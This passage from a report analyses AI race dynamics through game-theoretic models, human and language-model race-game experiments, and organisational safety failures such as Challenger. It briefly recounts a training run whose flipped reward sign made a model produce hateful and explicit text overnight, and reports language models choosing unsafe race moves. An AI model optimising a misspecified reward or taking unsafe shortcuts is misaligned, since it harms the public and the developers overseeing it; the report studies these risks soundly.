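Two rivals are enough to make this very dangerous, although a lone developer would have no reason to take the risk. Suppose winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe costs, and a technology that is 10% stronger beats a single rival about 95% of the time. For N players, Polborn's formula for the probability of catastrophe is

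1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)],

where π is the value of winning (0.1) and α is how strongly the contest favours the stronger technology (30). With two players the probability is 42%.

With five players, the formula gives a risk of 32%. That is too low, because the formula only checks whether a player would gain by loosening its restrictions by a tiny amount. At 32%, any one player would gain by loosening its restrictions by about 6% in a single step. The risk has to reach about 38% before no step of any size would benefit a player. So extra players reduce recklessness in this example, but by less than the formula predicts.

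More competitors make the race less dangerous because a small advantage helps a player less when it has more rivals. Loosening restrictions by 1% raises a player's chance of winning by about 7 percentage points against one rival, but by only about 5 against four. The harm it risks by doing so hardly changes, since a catastrophe is as bad for a player however many others die with it.

Polborn's result compares a small field with a larger one whose keenest player values winning just as much. In practice, any newcomer might be more reckless than all the existing players. If one of the five values winning at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the risk is about 54%, compared with 42% for the original two. A regulator who believed this model should worry more about who the least careful developer is than about how many developers there are.

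The figures also assume the safest equilibrium. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium too, because one player's restraint protects nobody if the others show none. Polborn follows earlier work in treating the safest equilibrium as the one players would naturally settle on. Settling on it seems harder for ten developers than for two, since each has to trust more competitors.

### What the models disagree about

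In the 2013 model, a team's own carelessness hurts it only when it wins, which happens less often when there are more competitors. In Polborn's model, being the most careless player is dangerous no matter who wins, and adding competitors doesn't reduce that danger.

Polborn's version seems more realistic in one respect, because several companies' systems are in use at the same time and any of them could cause harm. But in it, all the systems share one unknown danger point, so five equally loose systems are no more dangerous than one. If each system instead had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 19% with two systems and 41% with five. Developers use similar methods, so some faults are probably common to all their systems and others are particular to one company. The more faults are particular to one company, the worse it is to have many developers,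 even if each behaves a little better.

Gan also finds that labs race harder as their number grows, if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. This result doesn't depend on splitting resources among more labs, because each lab in Gan's model keeps its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool.

Competition can also slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long because they would rather learn from a rival's experiment than run their own. Such waiting is plausible for risky new products that are easy to copy. It seems less likely for frontier models, since a company that waits gives up revenue that would pay for its next model.

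There is little experimental evidence on whether the number of competitors matters. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play a race game in groups of three to five. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The leader at the end won a prize but could lose everything if it had often moved unsafely. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed from model to model. These results are very weak evidence about companies, because some of the AI players could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the game, and because only the winner risked losing everything, so the players faced no shared catastrophe.

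The case that more close rivals add danger seems stronger than the case against it. More rivals add danger in the 2013 model when capabilities are public, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, and in Gan's. Polborn's opposite result depends on newcomers being no more reckless than existing players and adding no dangers of their own, and both conditions look doubtful for AI.

### Should there be fewer developers?

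If close rivals add danger, mergers or limits on entry could reduce it. It is unclear how far consolidation should go, because the only result the models share is that one developer is safer than two. Cutting the number of developers from five to two reduces the danger in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues but increases it in Polborn's. The safety case for consolidation is therefore strongest for a monopoly, but the other drawbacks of consolidation are also greatest there.

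Concentrated power is the most serious of these drawbacks. The online essay *Should there be just one western AGI project* compares a single project with several. Centralising would leave no other Western project, give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI and tie the project more closely to the US government. The essay also considers how concentrated power would become even with several projects, and how well a single one could use markets or checks and balances. If one company would pull far ahead anyway, an official monopoly with strong checks might be less dangerous. The race models can't settle this because they count catastrophes caused by AI and leave out what the winner might do with an AI that works.

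A single developer would probably also face weaker outside scrutiny. With several developers, an employee who objects to one company's practices can find similar work at another, and customers and regulators can compare companies' safety records. Rivals also have a commercial reason to point out each other's failures. A monopoly would have less pressure to cut safety, but outsiders would find it harder to tell if it did. It is also unclear whether a single developer would be more secure. According to the essay, a centralised project would have more resources to protect its secrets, but might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

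Cowen prefers that the leading companies, including Meta and Google, be roughly tied for first place in a highly competitive market. In the 2013 model with public information, such a tie is the most dangerous outcome. People disagree partly because they differ on which danger worries them more. Someone who fears an accident should want a clear and careful leader, while someone who fears what a leader would do with its power should want a close race.

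Limiting the number of developers would also protect the companies already in the market, which is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to be suspicious when those companies ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A safety requirement that any newcomer can meet would reduce that pressure, and so would a cap on the number of licences. But a cap would also shield incumbents from future competition, so a company that insists on one needs a better argument than safety alone. In Polborn's model, the safety requirement is the better policy because it constrains the most reckless player, while a cap may leave that player in the market.

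Companies could also share safety work while remaining competitors, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes. Competition law may be an obstacle. Gan notes that US Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks the law could treat agreements about safety and the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output. Sharing safety research would avoid most of the harms of a monopoly, but each company would still have the same incentive to get ahead.

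## How do rivals react to each other as a race goes on?

Developers decide how careful to be with each new model, usually knowing something about what their rivals did last time. They can therefore follow a conditional strategy, in which a developer is safe or unsafe depending on what its rival did before. For example, a developer might start safe and then copy its rival's last move. Whether such strategies keep a race safe depends largely on how big the final prize is compared with what developers earn along the way.

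### A race of many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a W-step race between two developers. The first to finish wins a prize, B, and if both finish together they split it. A safe developer completes one step per round. An unsafe developer completes s steps (s > 1), so it needs only W/s rounds. In each round the two also share a smaller income, b, from the products they have so far, and a safe developer pays a cost, c, for its precautions. A developer that is unsafe in every round has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it is unsafe in half the rounds, the probability is p/2.

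This setback is much narrower than a catastrophe because it hurts only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a safe rival loses its earnings too, and got the same results when the prize was large. But a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and can lose only its small income per round, so this version doesn't represent a disaster that ruins everyone.

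The developers in this model don't calculate their best move. They copy whoever is doing well, which is the central idea of evolutionary game theory. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, traces the method to a 1973 study of animal contests by John Maynard Smith and George Price. In the race model, 100 imaginary developers compete in pairs, each with a fixed strategy. Now and then one of them compares its average payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The chance that it switches is

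1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead)),

where the lead is how much more the other developer earns and β is how strongly developers respond to such differences. With no lead the chance is 50%. At β = 0.1, a lead of 10 raises it to 73%. Developers also try a new strategy at random from time to time, so a strategy that has died out can come back.

### When unsafe play spreads

Suppose the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds at safe speed, and an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast. The income from each round is then small enough to ignore. Two safe developers each get half the prize after 100 rounds, or 50 per round. Two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time, so each gets 75 per round, ignoring setbacks. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round, and its rival gets almost nothing. Setbacks multiply the unsafe payoffs by 1 − p.

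| Setback probability p | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 15 |

Developers do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if B/(2W) > (1 − p)sB/(2W), which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s. When s is 1.5, p must be above 0.33.

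In a large population, safe play is more likely to displace unsafe play than the reverse if it earns more when developers are evenly split between the two. A safe developer earns B/(2W) against safe rivals and nothing against unsafe ones. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p)sB/W against safe rivals and half of that against unsafe ones, which adds up to 3(1 − p)sB/(2W). Safe play therefore has the advantage if 1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.78.

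When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe play spreads even though every developer would earn more if all were safe. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.6 and a stag hunt above 0.67, so trust could be enough to keep a race safe in the upper part of the zone but not in the lower part. Without trust, unsafe play spreads even at p = 0.7, because a safe developer that misjudges its rival loses the whole prize.

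More competitors make the race more dangerous in this model too. With five developers, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while the lower one stays at 0.33. A larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer, and one is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

### Where enforcing safety would do harm

When p is below 0.33, developers earn more on average if all of them are unsafe than if all are safe. At p = 0.2, each gets 60 per round in an all-unsafe race and 50 in an all-safe one, so a regulator that enforced safety would cut the average payoff by a sixth. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and warn against regulating it as if it were the dilemma zone.

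This advice is based on the developers' average payoff, which leaves out losses to everyone else. That may be reasonable when a product fails and its maker loses a year's work. But if the setback were a disaster for the public, a 20% chance of it would be intolerable, however much the developers gained from speed.

The innovation zone also exists only because the model averages payoffs over rounds, so a prize counts for more if it arrives sooner. If the prize were worth the same whenever it arrived, two unsafe developers would split the same 10,000 as two safe ones and bear the setbacks as well. Almost any value of p would then make them worse off than a safe pair, and the innovation zone would practically disappear. The upper threshold would also fall, leaving a dilemma zone from about 0 to 0.67. Getting a useful technology sooner has some value, so the truth is probably in between, but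 policy shouldn't rely on the exact figure of 0.33.

### Why copying a rival can come too late

With a large prize, a conditional developer does no better than one that is always safe. If it starts safe against a rival that is always unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round. It then copies its rival and matches its speed but never catches up, so the rival takes the whole prize. Adding conditional developers to the population therefore does not change either threshold.

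The conditional strategy of copying a rival works better in a very long race, where income from each round matters more than a distant prize. Han and colleagues use a race of a million steps with b = 4 and c = 1, so two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each before setbacks. A conditional developer loses very little income from one round at a disadvantage. If nobody ever detects unsafe work, always being safe prevails over always being unsafe only when p is above 0.64, while the conditional strategy does so when p is above 0.25.

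The second figure is probably too low. The payoff formula gives the conditional developer no risk of a setback, even when it has copied an unsafe rival in every round after the first. Including that risk raises the threshold to 0.5, which is also where two safe developers start to earn more than two unsafe ones. Below that threshold, Han and colleagues favour encouraging risk-taking in some long races, but this follows from their assumption that safety costs half of what a safe developer receives in each round.

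Frontier AI has features of both kinds of race. The leading companies already earn revenue that they could lose if their carelessness led a rival to become careless too, but AI that improves AI could be a much larger prize. In this model, the threat that rivals will copy unsafe behavior stops deterring developers when they think that prize is close.

### When a few developers have many more connections

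In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on networks, where each races only against its neighbours, adds up its payoffs from those races, and sometimes copies a neighbour that is doing better. To keep the analysis simple, the paper allows only two strategies, always safe and always unsafe.

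Having fewer rivals barely reduces unsafe play by itself. On a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours, unsafe play was nearly as common as in the basic model. It fell markedly on networks of 1,000 developers that still averaged four neighbours each but included a few hubs with far more. The fall was largest when a developer's rivals were often also rivals of each other. This reduction was concentrated in the upper part of the dilemma zone, and the hubs made little difference when setbacks were less likely.

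A likely reason is that neighbours copy a successful hub, which changes what the hub earns. At p = 0.6, an unsafe hub earns 60 from each safe neighbour, but its large total leads the neighbours to copy it, and it then earns 30 from each. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it earns 50 from each, so it stays successful and they keep copying it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, hubs no longer had larger totals, and the improvement almost vanished.

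Making a few of the best-connected developers always play safe, whatever they earned, greatly reduced unsafe play among the rest in the dilemma zone. In very long races, one permanently safe developer in the largest hub was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where more risk-taking would have raised average payoffs. But on the fully connected network, making 10% of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the others.

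The handful of companies at the frontier look more like the fully connected case, since nearly all of them compete with each other for customers, staff and chips. The hub result may apply better to the wider AI industry, where thousands of smaller firms watch a few large ones. But most of those smaller firms aren't trying to build the most capable system, so their imitation would do little to slow the race at the frontier.

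### What people did in a race game

The evolutionary model relies on assumptions about how players react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually react. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act for a company in a technological race.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. After each round, both saw the moves, earnings, positions and each player's accumulated risk. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at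 the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which took away everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who made unsafe moves in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback.

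The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often that person would be unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants in both groups were unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how often they were unsafe.

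With a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose unsafe moves would expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose safe ones. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, in which 64% of moves were unsafe. The difference between this group and the other two is statistically significant, so people did respond to risk, but only a little given how much the stakes changed.

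The remaining findings are exploratory. The researchers looked for these patterns after the planned tests had failed, and searching for enough patterns will turn up some by chance. The findings are therefore suggestions to test on new data. They come from a regression on 2,888 decisions made by 338 participants from round two onward. A positive coefficient means that an unsafe move was more likely.

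| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds of an unsafe move multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 | 1.8 | 0.002 |
| Being one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.048 |
| Own first move was unsafe | 0.217 | 1.2 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Own last move was unsafe | −0.193 | 0.82 | not significant |

(The p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect.)

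The clearest pattern is that people responded to their rival's last move. For someone who had just been safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of making an unsafe move, the estimated chance rose to about 65% if the rival's last move was unsafe. The link was weaker (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

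The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players had just been safe. After a participant's own unsafe move, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. A simpler regression that estimates one effect of position for all situations gives a coefficient of 0.065, which has the opposite sign and is not distinguishable from zero. The original effect also isn't significant when the regression leaves out the participant's first move. It is still plausible that people take risks to catch up, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

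The first-move result is also only suggestive, although the rules of the game give good reason to expect it. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe move lets a player finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, that single move carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Always being safe is therefore never an equilibrium in the researchers' evolutionary model of the experiment. The model includes a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. When two players using this strategy meet, they copy each other's unsafe moves for the rest of the game. If early moves have such lasting effects in real races, they also make the outcome harder to predict.

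That model did not predict the participants' behaviour well. With its standard settings, it predicts that the share of unsafe moves would drop from about 98% when the maximum risk is 60% to about 2% when it is 90%, but the participants' share did not drop at all. The model comes close to the participants' figures only if its players respond weakly to differences in payoff and often pick strategies at random.

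The biggest difference between this experiment and an AI catastrophe is that each participant's risk was private. A rival's setback didn't endanger them, and they could avoid a setback of their own by finishing second, which would not protect anyone in a catastrophe. At a maximum risk of 90%, staying half a step behind an always-unsafe rival was worth about 17 units, more than twice as much as drawing level. People might be more careful if their own unsafe moves could also ruin their rival, or they might give up on safety once they saw the rival putting both of them at risk. The experiment can't show which would happen. It also involved individuals playing for a few pounds, with no colleagues, regulators or customers to answer to.

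### AI models in the same game

A month after the human experiment appeared, Pham and colleagues published results from AI language models playing the same two-player game. They tested seven models and compared 60 player records from each with 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 56% for humans, 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

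The models also differed in what they reacted to. GPT-5-nano was rarely unsafe at any level of risk. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%. The human participants did not respond as strongly to risk. In a statistical analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it predicted almost nothing about GPT-5-nano's moves, which depended more on whether it was ahead or behind. Pham and colleagues also sorted all the records into 11 typical patterns of play. Humans appeared in every one, while Claude Opus 5 appeared in only two.

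The evidence that an AI player can state the rules correctly but fail to track the game comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It was right about the rules 97% of the time, but about the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. The seven may have done much better, but without the same test we can't distinguish a deliberate strategy from a tendency to choose whatever is labeled "safe".

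Like the results for larger groups, these are very weak evidence about companies, whose decisions about safety come from executives, staff and investors with money and reputations at stake. A language model's choices also depend heavily on its instructions. When Pham and colleagues changed the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks, the share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human participants' measured taste for risk, by contrast, was almost unrelated to how they played. The low rates for the Claude models and the high rates for the Gemini models are therefore no evidence that Anthropic is careful or that Google is reckless.

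## What makes an organisation keep or drop its safety procedures?

In the models described so far, organisations choose how safe to be in response to rivals and payoffs. Real organisations also have a compliance tendency, which is a standing inclination to follow or skip safety procedures whatever their rivals do. Some follow their procedures even when skipping them would benefit them, and others skip them even when no rival is close. Rivals respond to this tendency, so one organisation's habits can change how safe the whole race is.

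### A team that never cuts corners

The following calculation, which is new to this report, keeps the rules of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues but fixes one team's safety level in advance. It starts from the earlier example of two teams with e = 1, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities. In that example, both teams chose a safety level of 0.5, the risk of disaster was 50% and each team expected a payoff of 0.25.

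Suppose team A always takes full precautions, and team B knows this when it chooses its own safety level, s.

- A's score is its capability minus 1, and B's is its capability minus s. B wins unless A is more capable by more than 1 − s, which has probability s²/2.
- B gets s on average when it wins and, since e = 1, 0 when it loses. Its expected payoff is s(1 − s²/2).
- This is highest where 1 − 3s²/2 = 0, so B chooses s = √(2/3), or about 0.82.
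- B then wins 2/3 of the time and causes a disaster in 18% of its wins, for a total risk of about 12%. A wins the other 1/3 of the time with an AI that always works, so its payoff is 0.33.

When team A is more careful, team B gains a head start. A team that expects to win has more to lose from its own carelessness, so B becomes more careful too.

One team's recklessness also gives the other a reason to take fewer precautions. If A never takes any, B, with safety level s, wins only when its capability exceeds A's by more than s, which has probability (1 − s)²/2. B's payoff, s(1 − s)²/2, is highest at s = 1/3. At that level, A wins 7/9 of the time and always causes a disaster, while B wins 2/9 of the time and causes a disaster in two thirds of those cases. The total risk of disaster is 25/27, or about 93%.

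| What A does | B's safety level | Chance that A wins | Risk of disaster | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes full precautions | 0.82 | 33% | 12% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Chooses freely (0.5) | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Never takes precautions | 0.33 | 78% | 93% | 0 | 0.07 |

These results depend heavily on what B knows. If A became fully careful but B still expected it to choose 0.5, B would have no reason to change. A would then win only one time in eight, its payoff would halve to 0.125, and the risk would fall only to 44%.

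A also has to keep its habit when it could gain by dropping it. Once B has settled on 0.82, A could quietly lower its own safety level to about 0.70 and raise its payoff from 0.33 to 0.43. If B expected A to do this, the two would end up back at 0.5, so A benefits from its caution only because it doesn't recalculate.

B, however, must be a team that calculates how much precaution to take. If B never takes precautions regardless of what A does, it always beats a fully careful A, and disaster is certain.

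Whether caution benefits A also depends on μ. At μ = 0.25, where risk-taking counts for more, A's full caution still cuts the risk from 87.5% to 17%, but it lowers A's own payoff from 0.063 to 0.042. A breaks even at a μ of about 0.38. Below that, A's caution leaves it worse off, though everyone else still benefits.

Even at μ = 1, B earns more than A, so investors who compared the two would prefer B. In the imitation models of Han and colleagues, other developers would also copy B. A careful organisation can therefore make a race much safer and still be under pressure to change. Whether it changes depends on what happens inside it.

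### Who can stop a release

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold could make the O-ring seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

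Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that schedule pressure gradually reversed the burden of proof at NASA. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because it then determines whether the launch goes ahead. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Tests of a new AI model can be just as inconclusive. Two developers with the same test results will then make different decisions if one releases a model unless someone proves it dangerous and the other holds it back until someone shows it is safe.

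Whether an organisation keeps its safety procedures also depends on whom its safety staff answer to. NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. After NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had stayed silent about damage from falling foam, and so could not provide the checks and balances that were their job.

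Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers give a safety team the power to delay a release, even over the objections of managers who want to ship the product. They also recommend requiring written answers to safety objections. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends senior posts for safety staff and rewards for habitual critics, whom it calls curmudgeons. These recommendations come from studies of past disasters, not from trials at AI companies. The power to delay a release also gives little protection if the chief executive can replace whoever holds it.

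### Safety staff on a product timetable

Staff make most safety decisions over months, with whatever time and money the product schedule leaves. The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people working on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" in these studies covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

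In the studies, product teams set the timetable and budget, which leaves time only for surface-level checks. Leaders resist safety work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some staff burn out, and others choose projects with more resources. Startups struggle more with safety work than large companies do, which fits the idea that organisations fighting to survive have less time and money to spare for precautions.

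Safety procedures are hard to keep partly because nobody can count the accidents that a delay prevented, while managers can count new users. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Smart and colleagues, 2023) found that ethics staff at technology companies struggled because companies prioritised launches and because ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Staff also took a personal risk when they raised problems.

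At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School added that people keep quiet about safety concerns when they fear seeming incompetent or negative.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Ten said that work on reducing risks competed with business priorities. The other 25 did not necessarily disagree, since the subject may not have come up in their interviews. The interviews also showed that risks were harder to prioritise when it was unclear who was responsible for them.

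Deng and colleagues also found progress. Before about 2022, testing for unfair results mostly depended on individual enthusiasts. Since 2023, more companies have had dedicated staff and regular procedures, and some include good documentation in employees' performance targets. Practitioners say the best arguments for winning their leaders' support are regulation, customer demand, long-term profit and lower effort. An organisation's tendency to comply can therefore improve, and outsiders can help.

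It is unclear how far these findings apply to the leading developers, because the review covers the whole industry and counts how many studies mention a problem rather than how many companies have it. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and the people who agree to talk about this work may be the ones most frustrated by it. Only two studies included controlled experiments. The evidence is enough to show that product pressure commonly limits safety work, but not to rank Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

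### How a shortcut becomes normal

In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people at NASA gradually came to accept departures from safety standards because nothing terrible had happened yet. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The race models, by contrast, assume that a team knows when it is cutting safety.

Engineers had seen and recorded damage to the O-rings on earlier shuttle flights. They added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the shuttle was still experimental, although NASA treated it as an operational vehicle. Many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so it was easy to miss that one more anomaly was a sign of danger.

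A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a shortcut causes a disaster one time in 50, an organisation has a 67% chance of taking it 20 times without one. Staff can then cite those 20 successes against anyone who objects, and new staff may not know that it was ever a shortcut.

Knowing about this danger does not necessarily prevent it. Seventeen years after Challenger, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) identified the same process behind the loss of Columbia. NASA had kept flying even though foam may have come off on every mission. The board also held the White House and Congress partly responsible for the constraints NASA worked under.

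Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are drifting in the same way, because each model they release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. They concede that AI companies are much more aware of such risks than NASA was, and that the evidence is consistent with drift without proving it. A company that relaxes a rule may have learned that the rule was unnecessary. They propose checking whether companies change their safety policies after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or after a competitor's moves, which would suggest drift. This test is sensible, although a company can usually cite some new finding to justify a change.

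A large fine may deter a company that weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against the benefit, but it has little effect on a company whose staff believe they are following the rule.

### Can a good organisation prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic than Vaughan. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody planned (complexity), and one fault quickly leads to others (tight coupling).

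His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and the operators could not work out what was happening inside the reactor. A maintenance tag also covered the lights showing that another valve was closed. Each fault was minor, but nobody had trained for the combination.

Other researchers pointed to organisations that run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. The *Organizational Risks* part of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes their main habit as a preoccupation with failure. Staff report every mistake, study near misses and rehearse for surprises.

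Both theories are hard to test. Perrow's allows for long periods without an accident, so a good record doesn't refute it. Researchers chose the high-reliability organisations because they were already reliable, and other organisations may have had the same habits and failed anyway. The high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, also face little commercial competition.

Either theory can explain an accident at OpenAI. While tidying up code, researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. The model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and training continued overnight before anyone stopped it. Perrow would point out that one wrong character made a system meant to produce pleasant text do the opposite, while a high reliability theorist would ask why nobody was monitoring the training.

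AI seems closer to Perrow's dangerous category than to air traffic control. Its makers do not fully understand how it works, and anyone who obtains a copy can spread it quickly. The habits of high-reliability organisations are still worth having, but they depend on learning from small failures, and a developer may not have many of those before a large one. *Organizational Risks* therefore recommends focusing on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes, as well as on preventing them.

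The same work argues from history that disasters don't require competition. The space race had largely faded by the time of Challenger, and the Soviet state ran both the Chernobyl reactor and the laboratory in Sverdlovsk that released anthrax in 1979, killing at least 66 people. The point is fair, although Challenger's managers were under pressure from a launch schedule, which can be as strong as pressure from a rival. The argument weakens the safety case for a monopoly, because a single AI developer would have no rival but could still set itself deadlines and get used to its own shortcuts.

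### Compliance on paper

An organisation can also keep following its safety procedures after they have stopped serving their purpose. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners feared that tight budgets were turning their work into a box-ticking exercise. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to justify the model.

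Regulation does not always make safety procedures effective. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely supplied the expertise to do it properly. A legal duty gave safety staff a good argument for more resources, but a company could also meet that duty by just filling in a form.

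Secrecy helps the gap between a company's safety policy and its practice persist. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack an AI system to find its faults, notes that companies have strong reasons not to publish the results, which could damage their reputations. Outsiders who read the policy then can't see whether the company follows it.

Comparing published safety policies shows little about whether developers follow them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the documents in which developers state which dangers they test for and how they will respond. It gave xAI, the developer of Grok, 50% for risk culture, citing a line about surveying employees, and 75% for speak-up culture, because the framework promises to protect whistleblowers. Such promises are worth having, but the scores measure only what the document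 says. It would be more informative to know whether a safety procedure had ever stopped xAI from releasing something it wanted to release.

### What competition did in other industries

The best measurements of how competition affects compliance come from car inspections. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million exhaust-emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, but facilities could still compete by passing cars that should have failed. They had a reason to do so, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

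Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since only 7% of cars failed, an extra competitor turned roughly one failure in a hundred into a pass. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the effect faded after about the sixth.

The researchers did not assign competitors at random, so busy areas might have differed in other ways. Several comparisons make cheating the most likely explanation:

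- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby.
- Mechanics could cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes. The rules made this easier for cars built before 2001, and competition raised pass rates for those cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.
- New facilities responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

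The difference between older and newer cars is encouraging because a test that was harder to fake removed nearly all of the effect, even though the mechanics and their competitors were the same. Polborn's case for extra competitors depends on newcomers being no more reckless than existing players, so it is less encouraging that new facilities were more lenient when they had rivals nearby.

The comparison with AI is limited because drivers wanted lenient inspections, whereas few customers want an unsafe AI. The closest parallel may be an outside evaluator that developers choose and pay, since it could lose business by being strict.

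Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by fitting its cars with devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports that fiercer competition was linked to more cheating in mathematical models that combined emissions data with measures of competition.

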